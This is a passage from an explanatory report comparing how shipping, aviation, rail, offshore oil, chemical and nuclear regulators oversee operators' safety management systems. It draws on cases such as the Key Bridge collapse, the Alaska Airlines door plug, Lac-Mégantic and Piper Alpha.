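In May 2026 US prosecutors unsealed 18 charges against two Synergy companies and a technical superintendent, a shore manager who looked after the *Dali*. CBS News' *Criminal trial set for October for operator of ship* lists conspiracy, obstruction and violating the Ports and Waterways Safety Act among the charges. Prosecutors allege that staff knew the pump was dangerous and used it on three other ships. They also allege that employees falsified safety inspections and gave false documents to the NTSB and a grand jury.

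US federal law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if they are not directors. Prosecutors in the Key Bridge case therefore do not face the obstacle that ended the P&O trial, and can build their case on what a superintendent wrote or hid. They said the evidence would include data from more than 100 electronic devices, according to 92Q's *Federal Judge Sets 2027 Trial Date in Key Bridge Collapse Criminal Case*.

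Synergy calls the charges baseless. In The Maritime Executive's *Dali's Operator Responds to DOJ as $2.25B Maryland Settlement is Finalized* (2026), it blames a hidden manufacturing defect and argues that the pump had nothing to do with the accident. The NTSB's report supports Synergy's account of the first blackout but contradicts its account of the second. Prosecutors claim that the right pump would have let the ship regain power and pass safely under the bridge. That is also disputable, because the main engine had already stopped before the pump's failure caused the second blackout. The court may have to decide how much control the crew could have recovered in the time left.

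The two companies pleaded not guilty to a revised indictment on 31 July 2026, according to WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026). Their trial is due to start on 4 October 2027. The superintendent had not been brought to the United States when the judge set that date.

Prosecutors separately charged the ship's chief engineer with failing to tell the Coast Guard about hazardous conditions. He admitted a safety violation on 18 June 2026 (Soisson, 2026, *Key Bridge collapse probe*). Under an agreement with prosecutors, he can avoid a conviction if he meets its terms (CBS News, *Dali's chief engineer latest to face criminal charges in Key Bridge collapse*).

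The threat of prosecution has also made it harder for the civil court to find out what happened. Lawyers for the claimants said that the captain had invoked his right to silence throughout six hours of questioning and that the engine control room crew would not testify, according to CBS News' *Lawyers for Key Bridge collapse victims blast Dali operator for alleged coverup*. Synergy later argued for delaying the civil trial until after the criminal case, so that witnesses could speak without fear of prosecution. The claimants replied that some families had lost their main earner and could not afford to wait, according to CBS News' *Judge denies request to delay civil trial for owner, operator of ship*.

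Grace Ocean and Synergy had asked the court to limit their liability to $43.7 million, which they said was the value of the ship and its cargo. But they agreed to pay the State of Maryland $2.25 billion, about fifty times as much, and have settled with some of the victims' families for undisclosed sums. Maryland is still pursuing the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries.

The civil trial was due to begin on 1 June 2026. The judge first refused to postpone it, then agreed to pause the litigation until the criminal case ends. Claimants who have not settled must therefore wait until at least late 2027 to learn whether the $43.7 million limit applies to them.

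## How do aviation and railway regulators certify the operator?

After the *Dali* disaster, the NTSB compared shipping's ISM Code unfavourably with the safety management model in commercial aviation. Airlines already needed a government certificate to fly when regulators began asking them for an SMS, so the United States made the SMS a condition of operating instead of creating a separate document like shipping's Document of Compliance. The European Union, by contrast, issues train operators a certificate based mainly on their SMS. In both industries a public authority assesses the operator, whereas a shipping company can often choose a private body to do it.

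### Annex 19

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, publishes its standards as annexes to a 1944 convention, and governments write them into their own law. Annex 19, on safety management, has applied since November 2013. It divides an SMS into four components:

- safety policy and objectives, which include naming who is accountable;
- safety risk management, or finding hazards, assessing them and controlling them;
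- safety assurance, or checking that the controls work;
- safety promotion, or training staff and telling them what the company has learned.

This is much the same loop as in shipping, but Annex 19 explicitly requires companies to manage the risks of change and measure their safety performance. IMO's experts and the NTSB have wanted shipping to do both better.

ICAO has gradually widened the annex. ICAO says an amendment that took effect for governments in November 2019 extended the SMS requirement to makers of engines and propellers. According to ICAO's *Safety Management*, a second amendment applies from 26 November 2026. It has a chapter on "safety intelligence", which means turning safety data into information managers can act on. TrustFlight (2025), a software vendor, says the amendment also extends SMS requirements to certified heliports and operators of remotely piloted aircraft.

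### Who needs an SMS in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put Annex 19's requirements into a regulation called Part 5. Part 5 has applied to American airlines since 2018, according to Vertical Mag's *FAA issues final rule mandating SMS for part 135 operators* (2024).

In April 2024 the FAA extended Part 5 to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and some manufacturers. King Air Magazine's *Affected Operators Should Act Now on Expanded SMS Mandate* reports nearly 1,850 charter and commuter operators and more than 700 air tour providers. According to AEA's *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS*, the manufacturers covered are those that hold FAA approval for both an aircraft's design and its production, and those that license their designs to other producers. Congress had ordered the FAA to cover manufacturers after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed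 in 2018 and 2019.

A charter operator has until 28 May 2027 to send the FAA a declaration of compliance. NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses, warns in its *Member Update* that a company must have its SMS running before it signs the declaration.

The FAA does not issue a separate SMS certificate in return for the company's declaration. The company keeps its operating certificate, and inspectors check the SMS as part of their normal oversight. If the system is seriously deficient, the FAA can take action against that certificate. The company therefore does not have to satisfy a paid auditor, but until an inspector visits, the FAA has only the company's declaration to rely on. Thousands of operators face the same deadline, so some may wait a long time for a visit.

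### The accountable executive

Part 5 requires every company to name an accountable executive with final authority over its operations and control of the money and staff they need. In most companies this will be the chief executive. The accountable executive signs the safety policy, makes sure the SMS works throughout the company, regularly reviews safety performance and orders action where it is poor. A safety manager can do the daily work, but the executive remains ultimately responsible.

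Unlike shipping's designated person ashore, an accountable executive controls the budget and can pay to fix safety problems. If a charter company's safety manager reports that pilots are too tired to fly safely, the executive can hire more pilots or cancel flights.

This arrangement depends on the executive hearing about the tired pilots. A chief executive who sees only a monthly page of green indicators can sign every document Part 5 requires without knowing much about the company's safety problems.

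### A risk matrix at work

Many aviation companies decide which hazards need action by using a risk matrix, a table with the likelihood of an accident along one side and its severity along the other. The cell where the two ratings meet gives the decision. Part 5 requires companies to assess risk but lets them choose the method.

Suppose a charter company wants to start winter flights to a mountain airport in a small jet that carries eight people. The runway is short and ends at a steep drop. The company uses this invented matrix:

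| Chance of the accident per landing | Damage only | 1 to 5 deaths | More than 5 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Sign-off | Stop | Stop |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Accept | Sign-off | Stop |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | Accept | Accept | Sign-off |
| Less than 1 in 10 million | Accept | Accept | Accept |

"Stop" means no flights until the risk falls. "Sign-off" means a senior manager must review the precautions and accept the remaining risk in writing.

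The safety manager considers the risk that the jet slides off the end of an icy runway. All eight people would probably die, so the severity is in the right-hand column. After talking to pilots who know the airport, the manager estimates the chance at 1 in 20,000 landings. For that severity and likelihood, the matrix gives "Stop".

The company then bans landings on an icy runway, requires a longer safety margin on a wet one, and uses only captains who have trained for the airport. The manager now estimates the chance at 1 in a million. The matrix result is "Sign-off", and the director of operations approves the flights for one winter, with a review in spring.

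The new estimate is the weakest part of this decision. If the company makes 200 landings there each winter, a million landings would take 5,000 winters. The spring review can show whether captains obeyed the ban on icy landings, but it can't show whether the true risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 50,000, so a manager who wants the flights to go ahead can easily choose the lower figure.

The matrix also puts an accident with a chance of 1 in 200,000 in the same row as one with a chance of 1 in 9 million, although the first is 45 times as likely.

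The matrix can even rank risks in the wrong order, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically in 2008. An accident that kills four people and happens once in 200,000 landings causes an average of 20 deaths per million landings, while one that kills eight and happens once in 5 million landings causes 1.6. Yet under this matrix, the first risk is accepted automatically and the second goes to a senior manager.

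Finally, a matrix rates hazards one at a time, even though ten hazards that each pass could together make a route too dangerous. Despite these faults, a matrix can help a company sort a long list of hazards quickly, but the company should not rely on a cell's colour or label for a close or important decision.

### Boeing's SMS on paper

Boeing had an SMS before Part 5 required manufacturers to have one. When the FAA first considered such a rule in 2009, Boeing replied that it supported the principles but expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance to be small. It preferred companies to adopt SMS voluntarily.

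In 2015 Boeing promised to implement an SMS as part of a settlement with the FAA over alleged quality and certification failures. The system was therefore "voluntary" only in that no regulation required it. The FAA accepted it in December 2020, and it began operating in June 2021.

Congress had meanwhile ordered a review by outside experts and FAA staff. The panel looked mainly at the part of Boeing that approves aircraft work on the FAA's behalf. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven staff surveys and held over 250 interviews. Its report came out in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

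The panel found that Boeing's written procedures matched the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but many employees did not know what the SMS was for or what their role in it was. The documents were complicated and kept changing. Boeing revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023 and explained the changes only as "Major Rewrite". The company counted how many people completed SMS training but did not measure whether they could apply it.

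Boeing had a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to report concerns to their managers. Managers did not consistently enter those reports into the SMS. A manager might also have to investigate a report from their own chain of command while deciding the pay and promotion of the people involved.

Boeing had put most of its effort into risk management and neglected some of the other three components. It had detailed procedures for applying the SMS to product decisions, but none for identifying business decisions that could affect safety. Staff also told the panel that the SMS was not meant to disrupt older safety processes, so the two ran side by side and employees struggled to tell them apart.

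The panel also examined Boeing executives' pay. Product safety made up about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022, which is better evidence of the company's priorities than the wording of its safety policy. That year the policy said "we make safety our top priority". In August 2023, Boeing changed this to "safety is our foundation", although Congress had already ordered the FAA to make manufacturers adopt a code of ethics that called safety their highest priority. The panel remarked that regulators may find it hard to enforce such a phrase.

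The FAA later agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 lost a door plug from its side while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills the opening for an exit the airline doesn't need. The cabin lost pressure at about 14,800 feet. The pilots landed safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

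Boeing delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have stopped the door plug from sliding upwards. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs how this happened at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington.

On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, had to replace them, but only Boeing's staff could open the plug to give Spirit's workers access. Boeing's rules required a "removal record" for such work. The record would have listed the steps for putting everything back and triggered an inspection afterwards. On 17 September, someone wrote in the factory's messaging system that a removal record was needed first.

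The next morning somebody opened the plug without creating one. Boeing had 24 people on its door team, but the man who normally did this job was on leave for two days. Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when none of the door team was on duty. An employee's photograph from that evening shows the plug shut and at least three pieces of hardware missing. On 20 September, an inspector signed off the related work after checking that the steps on the order had signatures. She did not look at the aircraft, and wall panels already covered the plug by then. Investigators never established who opened or closed the plug.

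Boeing's instruction on removal records was more than 50 pages long and had more text on when workers did not need a record than on when they did. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years, often adding material to fix the latest misunderstanding, which made it harder to use. Boeing and the FAA dealt with 16 compliance problems involving the instruction between 2018 and 2023.

Production line workers had also become less experienced. Boeing lost many older workers during the pandemic and then hired quickly, often taking people who had never worked in manufacturing. A senior executive told investigators that she knew of no risk assessment of this change. Four of the five door workers investigators interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors, and none of those four had ever opened a door plug.

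### The SMS on the factory floor

The NTSB asked 15 production staff, managers and contractors about Boeing's SMS. None could say what it was or what the company's safety policy required. Most thought "safety culture" meant avoiding injuries at work, such as falls and cuts.

Boeing had found the general hazard behind the missing bolts but had not yet done enough about it when the plug blew out. In June 2023, three months before anyone opened the plug, Boeing had used its SMS to start a risk review called "Removals" because of repeated problems with the instruction. That review was still going on at the time of the blowout. The NTSB's conclusion that the SMS was immature and had not proactively identified the risk that led to the missing bolts is therefore a little too simple.

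The missing removal record was probably not typical of door plugs. Boeing found records for 62 earlier openings or removals, but its search could not have found unrecorded ones. Inspections after the accident are better evidence. The FAA grounded the 737-9s with door plugs until airlines had checked them, and all the plugs on the inspected aircraft had their bolts.

The FAA had accepted Boeing's SMS because Boeing had set up the necessary processes and was carrying them out, but the FAA did not audit the system afterwards. The inspectors the NTSB interviewed had not been trained to oversee an SMS, and a manager said there was no guidance on overseeing a voluntary one. The expert panel doubted that the FAA was ready to oversee the manufacturers that Part 5 would soon cover.

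The NTSB expects that a compulsory SMS under FAA oversight will help, but the new duty will change little if inspectors check it the way they checked Boeing's quality management system. That system was also compulsory, and the FAA had approved and audited it. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, but none of these mentioned the instruction on removals. The FAA also normally destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made recurring problems harder to recognise.

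The FAA can improve those methods, and the NTSB recommended that it track recurring faults and check whether corrections work. The NTSB also asked the FAA to set up an independent review of Boeing's safety culture, according to its report *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*. The NTSB had planned its own survey of Boeing's workers but dropped the plan after a seven-week strike because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions in September 2023.

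Boeing simplified the instruction in June 2024 and now lets only workers with extra training start a removal. By May 2027, the company must have a safety management system that complies with Part 5.

### Europe's single safety certificate

The European Union's 2016 railway safety directive requires a train operator to have a single safety certificate before it can run trains on the main network. The certificate covers particular types of service in a particular area and lasts up to five years.

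A freight company that wants to run trains from Antwerp to Lyon applies to the European Union Agency for Railways, which assesses its SMS against a common set of EU requirements. These include requirements on leadership, risk assessment, staff competence, emergencies and the management of change. The Belgian and French safety authorities check how the company will meet their national rules. If the company passes all these checks, the agency issues one certificate that is valid in both countries.

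An operator that will run trains in only one country can apply to the agency or to that country's safety authority, which would assess the SMS instead of the agency. The company that manages the track needs a separate authorisation from its national authority.

National authorities also supervise operators after certification. If the French authority finds a serious danger, it can immediately restrict or suspend the freight company's operations. If the company no longer meets the conditions for its certificate, the authority can ask the agency to restrict or revoke it.

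This system goes further towards common standards than shipping, where each flag State issues its own Document of Compliance. But a new train operator has no record of running trains, so assessors have to judge it on its plans, and they can't issue interim certificates as shipping does. More therefore depends on national authorities visiting new operators soon after they start and telling the agency what they find.

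### Lac-Mégantic

In 2001, earlier than most countries, Canada began requiring federally regulated railways to set up an SMS, but it did not at first make them get a certificate based on it. Railways had to send information about their SMS to Transport Canada, the government's transport department, which was supposed to audit them.

One of these railways was the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic (MMA), a small company with lines in Quebec and the north-eastern United States. On the night of 5 July 2013, an MMA driver working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set the hand brakes on seven vehicles and left one engine running to keep up the pressure in the air brakes.

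The driver tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test couldn't show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. Canada's Transportation Safety Board later calculated that he would have needed at least 17 hand brakes.

Shortly before midnight the running engine caught fire. Firefighters put it out and shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions required, and then left with an MMA employee. With the engine off, air slowly leaked from the brakes. Around one in the morning the train began to roll. It reached about 100 kilometres an hour and derailed in the centre of the town, where the oil caught fire and killed 47 people.

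### What investigators found at the railway and the regulator

The Transportation Safety Board's August 2014 report listed 18 causes and contributing factors. They included the hand brakes, a poor engine repair months earlier, weak training and supervision, the railway's SMS, and the government's oversight of it.

MMA wrote its SMS in 2002 but did not start to implement it until 2010, and by 2013 it still did not work properly. Some important processes were missing, and staff did not use others effectively. For example, MMA changed to one-person crews without thoroughly identifying and managing the risks. A second crew member might have questioned the number of hand brakes or the way the driver tested them, though nobody can be sure.

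Transport Canada's Quebec office did not audit MMA's SMS until 2010, even though its inspectors had repeatedly found problems at the railway. It then did only a few limited audits and had no procedure for checking that MMA had done what it promised in response. Headquarters in Ottawa did not monitor the Quebec office closely enough to notice these gaps.

The regulators of both MMA and Boeing knew about recurring faults and accepted the companies' plans for correcting them, but did not make sure that the plans had worked. MMA was in a worse position because for eight years it had a written SMS that it mostly did not put into practice, whereas Boeing was using its system but had not fully extended it to the production line.

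Transport Canada had also neglected railways other than MMA. In a November 2013 report that mainly covered the years before the derailment, Canada's Auditor General found that the department had completed only about a quarter of its planned SMS audits over three years. Most of those audits covered just a few parts of a railway's system, so they gave little assurance about the rest.

### Measuring whether it works

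Canada tightened its rules by requiring federal railways to hold an operating certificate from 2015. New SMS regulations required each railway to name an accountable executive, as in aviation. The Transportation Safety Board had also asked Transport Canada to audit railways often and thoroughly enough to confirm that their safety processes were effective.

In 2021, a follow-up audit by the Auditor General found that Transport Canada was planning its inspections better and doing more of them. But the department's own audits still mainly checked whether railways had the processes that the regulations required, and it had not assessed how effective those processes were. It also could not show that its oversight had made railways safer.

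Some of this is hard to measure because disasters like Lac-Mégantic are so rare that a railway with a bad SMS can go for decades without one. But a regulator doesn't have to wait for accidents. Inspectors could visit parked trains at night without warning, count the hand brakes and test whether they hold. If too many trains fail, the railway would have to correct its training or supervision, and the inspectors could return six months later to repeat the checks. At Boeing, inspectors could choose aircraft on the production line, look for parts that workers had recently removed and check whether each removal was recorded.

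## How do offshore oil, chemical and nuclear regulators control the operator?

An airline's certificate covers the whole company, but regulators of oil platforms, chemical plants and nuclear reactors often approve each site separately, because one accident at a site can kill hundreds of people. In Britain, an oil company has to show the government that a particular platform is acceptably safe, and its safety management system (SMS) is only part of the evidence. The United States requires oil and chemical companies to have a management system, but they don't need approval for it before they start work.

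### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform that Occidental Petroleum ran in the North Sea, about 190 kilometres from Aberdeen. On the night of 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed it and killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

The platform used a "permit-to-work" system, in which a supervisor signs a form describing the work and the precautions before anyone starts a risky job. When the job is finished, the workers return the form so that the operators know they can use the equipment again.

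Two permits covered the same pump that day, which handled condensate, a light and very flammable liquid. One was for an overhaul that nobody had started, and the other was for testing the pump's safety valve. Contractors had removed the valve and covered the opening with a metal plate, but they could not put the valve back before the day shift ended.

Shortly before ten, the platform's other condensate pump stopped, and the night crew could not restart it. They knew the first pump's overhaul had not begun, so they decided to use that pump. They did not know its valve was missing, because the two permits did not refer to each other, the control room did not keep the forms for suspended jobs, and the day shift had not mentioned the valve at the handover. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that condensate had probably leaked past the plate and exploded.

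Other failures made the disaster much worse. The crew had switched the firefighting pumps to manual because divers were in the water, and after the explosion nobody could reach the controls. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil or gas into the pipelines connected to Piper Alpha. Many victims died from smoke in the living quarters while waiting for instructions.

Occidental had already had a warning in September 1987, when a worker died on the platform. The company pleaded guilty to charges that involved its permits and shift handovers. A government inspector visited in June 1988 and was satisfied with what the company had done since. Lord Cullen thought such inspections were too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

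### The British safety case

Lord Cullen's report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to HSE, the workplace safety regulator. New regulations in 1992 required a safety case for every installation. Operators of existing installations had until late 1995 to get their safety cases accepted, and a new installation cannot start operating until its safety case is accepted.

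In the safety case, the company must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show how it controls them. It must also show that people can shelter and escape, and that its SMS is adequate. An SMS auditor might find that a platform has a good permit procedure, but HSE's specialists can also ask what happens if the procedure fails, for example whether a wall would protect the control room from an explosion.

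The company must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means it has to take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the chance of an explosion that kills 20 people is 1 in 5,000 a year, and a blast wall would cut it to 1 in 20,000. Over 25 years, the wall would prevent an average of 0.075 deaths. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £150,000. The company would normally still have to build the wall if it cost £400,000, because that is more than the benefit but not grossly disproportionate to it.

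If the engineers had estimated both chances to be ten times lower, the benefit would be only £15,000 and the company could reasonably refuse to build the wall. These estimates of rare accidents are as uncertain as those in an airline's risk matrix, but here a government specialist can challenge them before the platform starts work.

The company must review each safety case at least every five years and get HSE to accept any major change. It also has to hire independent experts to check the equipment that prevents major accidents.

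A safety case can still become paperwork that does little to improve safety. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for its safety case had left many hazards unresolved, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. A company writing a safety case wants to conclude that its installation is safe, so the reviewer has to look for evidence that it isn't.

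A regulator that approves platforms one at a time can also miss a problem at head office. If a company with twelve platforms cuts its maintenance budget, HSE may see the effects on all of them before anyone questions the budget. Since 2015, British regulations have partly addressed this by requiring a check that a company is capable of acting as an offshore operator. The licensing authority can end the appointment of a company that is no longer capable.

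### The American rule after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore oil and gas in the US, was already considering a compulsory SMS in 2006. Its proposal, *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas*, reports eight public comments on the idea. Four commenters wanted an SMS to remain voluntary, although three of them would have accepted a limited rule as a fallback.

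In 2009 the agency proposed a rule requiring four of the thirteen elements in the oil industry's own standard, from the American Petroleum Institute (API): hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures and equipment upkeep. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which now regulates offshore safety, explains that accident reports had often shown poor awareness of risk and poor discipline (BSEE, 2024).

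On 20 April 2010, before the agency had finished the rule, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP operated the well, but Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of its crew. In the days before the blowout, BP repeatedly changed its plan for temporarily closing the well and did not formally assess the risks.

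The rig also had certificates under shipping's ISM Code because it was a mobile unit registered in the Marshall Islands. But the US Coast Guard's investigation later found serious failures in Transocean's safety management, the kind of weakness the Code was written to correct.

The government issued a compulsory rule within six months, as Safety+Health's *Final rule requires oil rig safety management systems* reported. The rule required all thirteen elements of the API standard, and a second rule in April 2013 added four more. The government's online text of the regulations, eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, still listed the same seventeen in August 2026.

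Three of the 2013 additions give workers a larger role in safety. Anyone on board can stop work that poses an imminent danger, and companies must consult employees about the system and have a procedure for reporting unsafe conditions. The fourth requires companies to make clear who has final authority on each facility at any moment. On the Deepwater Horizon, the captain and the manager in charge of drilling were unsure which of them was in command during the emergency.

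The rule goes further than the ISM Code on management of change. A company must review changes to equipment, procedures, materials, operating conditions and personnel (including contractors) before making them. It doesn't have to send its SMS to BSEE for approval, but BSEE can ask to see it at any time. BSEE approves drilling plans and permits separately.

### Who audits the American operators

The operator must have its system audited within two years of starting and every three years after that. Under the 2010 rule, it could use its own qualified staff for these audits, according to the National Academies. Since June 2015, it has had to hire an accredited audit firm. The lead auditor can't be affiliated with the operator, but the rest of the team can include the operator's employees.

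The auditors examine the company's offices and at least 15% of its facilities. BSEE receives the audit plan 30 days before the audit. Within 60 days after the audit, it receives the findings and a plan for correcting them. If BSEE is worried about an operator, it can order another audit at the operator's expense. It can also fine the operator or start proceedings to disqualify it from operating offshore.

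The operator pays the audit firm, but the Center for Offshore Safety accredits it, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2016). API, the operators' trade association, set up the Center after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster had recommended an industry safety body independent of API, because API also lobbies for oil companies. BSEE does have some control over both the Center and the audit firms, because it has to approve the Center as accreditor and can audit it.

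### What BSEE learned from fifty audits

*Pipeline & Gas Journal* wrote in 2016 that audits had significantly changed how companies worked. The regulator, BSEE, produced a less encouraging analysis, which compared the 50 audit reports it received between late 2020 and 2023 with earlier ones.

| Average deficiencies per audit | 2014 to 2017 | 2017 to 2020 | 2020 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seventeen elements | 9.4 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
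| The five elements with most deficiencies | 4.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| The other twelve | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The total fell, but the five worst elements did not improve. They are the four elements the government had wanted to require in 2009 and safe work practices, which cover permits like those on Piper Alpha. Most companies had written the procedures, but auditors found crews did not follow them consistently. Some companies had missed inspections of critical equipment, and some had changed personnel without assessing the risks.

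These counts depend on how strict the auditors were, so they are an imperfect measure of safety. BSEE also found that companies' safety and environmental performance had levelled off and sometimes worsened.

Many companies responded to the audits by correcting a document or restocking protective equipment, which did not fix the cause of the problem. In a few cases, a company's plan still seemed inadequate after BSEE had asked for a better one. Some auditors also wrote very similar praise in many of their reports.

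The most worrying gap concerns drilling rigs. Of the 48 rigs and similar vessels active in early 2023, 24 had never been part of an audit, although the American rule followed a disaster on a rig. Rigs often work for an operator for only a few months, so the operator can argue that a new arrival has too few records to audit, or that a rig about to leave isn't worth auditing. Because the rule applies to the operator, a rig can work for one company after another without an auditor ever going on board. A ship also moves between customers, but it has its own safety certificate and audits.

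BSEE can change the list of facilities that a company proposes to audit, but it doubts that the current rule lets it require the list to include active rigs. It has proposed telling companies' leaders that it may take enforcement action if they don't correct the underlying causes. It also listed a third version of the rule among its plans (BSEE, 2025).

### American chemical plants

Chemical accidents also led to compulsory safety management. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. The following year, Congress told two agencies to write rules.

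The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992 to protect workers. The standard applies to processes with large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals, and its fourteen elements include hazard analysis, management of change and emergency planning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires many of the same measures under its Risk Management Program of 1996, which is meant to protect the public and the environment. Each site must also file a plan with the EPA that describes what a serious release could do to its neighbours.

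Neither agency approves the company's management system before the plant starts. Both require an audit every three years, but the plant's own staff can do it. OSHA requires only that at least one auditor know the process, so an engineer could audit colleagues' work.

### The fight over independent audits

The EPA has changed its position several times on whether some plants must use outside auditors. In 2017 it required an independent audit after a serious accident, but it repealed the requirement in 2019, before most of the 2017 rule had taken effect. In 2024 it restored the requirement and gave plants until May 2027 to comply. In February 2026 it proposed to weaken or repeal the requirement again (EPA, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026).

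The EPA could repeal the audit requirement or apply it only to plants that have two reportable accidents within five years. Under the second option, it would collect data on the audits, and the requirement would expire after ten years. In an August note, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final decision later that year.

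The EPA accepts that some plants audit themselves badly and that independent audits have helped in individual enforcement cases. But it says it has no figures showing that they would improve compliance across the industry, and doesn't know whether there are enough qualified auditors. It also worries that a poor audit could draw a plant's staff away from more important safety work.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* objects that the EPA had already made the case for the rule in 2024. The group, which campaigned for the rule, says officials repeatedly asked it for proof that they should not roll the rule back. It also thinks the proposal closely follows the industry's wishes.

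The EPA is right that the evidence is limited. The Gujarat experiment showed that outside auditors report more honestly when the factory doesn't choose or pay them, but it did not compare outside auditors with a company's own staff. An American plant that picks its outside auditor might get a report no more honest than one from its own staff.

The EPA's argument for waiting until a plant has had two accidents is weaker. The agency says it can't predict which plants will have a second one, and notes that 522 of the 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013 did not have another within ten years. But the other 35% did, whereas about 6% of all the roughly 12,000 plants in the program (757) had an accident between 2014 and 2023. A past accident therefore helps predict another, even if part of the difference is because large plants have more equipment that can fail.

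The audits are also a small part of the cost. The EPA estimates that its proposal would save companies about $240 million a year, with only $7.5 million of that coming from repealing the independent audits. Most of the savings come from dropping requirements to consider and adopt safer technology.

The two-accident option would provide little data, because only 57 plants had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023. To find out whether independent audits work, the EPA could assign them at random to half of the plants that have had one accident and compare the two groups.

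### Europe's Seveso rules

The European Union's rules are named after Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. The current directive, Seveso III, dates from 2012 and divides sites into two tiers by how much dangerous material they hold.

Every site must have a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier site must carry out its policy through an SMS and show in a safety report that the system is in operation. The system has to cover seven subjects:

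- organisation and staff;
- major hazards;
- control of operations;
- management of change;
- emergencies;
- monitoring of performance;
- audit and review.

A lower-tier site can use simpler arrangements that suit its risks.

Like a British safety case, the report links the management system to a particular site. The company sends it to the authorities before starting operations and reviews it at least every five years. Officials inspect upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless they have an inspection plan based on each site's risks. They must ban the use of a site if its precautions against major accidents are seriously deficient.

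### Nuclear power

A company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor, and under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety the licence holder has the "prime responsibility" for safety. It cannot transfer this responsibility to the contractors it hires to maintain the reactor, and the regulator's approval does not remove it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body, sets out managers' duties in *Leadership and Management for Safety* (GSR Part 2), published in 2016. Senior managers must set up a single management system that covers safety along with matters such as cost, security and quality, so that decisions about the others don't harm safety. They should spend the most effort where the risks are greatest. Unlike the ISM Code, the document also requires regular assessments of leadership and safety culture, including independent ones.

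GSR Part 2 does not bind countries unless they adopt it, and national regulators decide how to apply it. British nuclear licences, for example, require companies to control organisational changes that could affect safety. A company that wants to cut its engineering staff must first assess the effect on safety. This is one of the few rules in any industry that directly cover the head-office decisions an SMS is supposed to control.

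In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has full-time inspectors at each plant. They can see how staff behave day to day, which an auditor who visits one day a year can't.

### INPO and the power of other companies

American nuclear companies also inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, because they realised that a serious accident at one plant could close all the others. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the best in the industry and gives it a confidential rating.

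INPO can't take away a licence, but it can embarrass a chief executive in front of others. Its ratings can also affect what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer. The ratings are confidential, so it is hard to tell how much difference these pressures make.

In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that the problem went well beyond the operators and that senior management had failed to deal with it. The company's two top executives left in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989. The shutdown order gave INPO's criticism much of its force.

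Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry bodies have been key to improving safety in nuclear power and aviation. The Peach Bottom case supports this, but INPO doesn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO's teams or the NRC's inspectors discovering it.

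INPO would also be hard to copy in shipping or the chemical industry. American nuclear operators are few, mostly don't compete for the same customers, and each depend on public trust in all of them. But a shipping company may gain business when a competitor's ships are detained.

### The regimes compared

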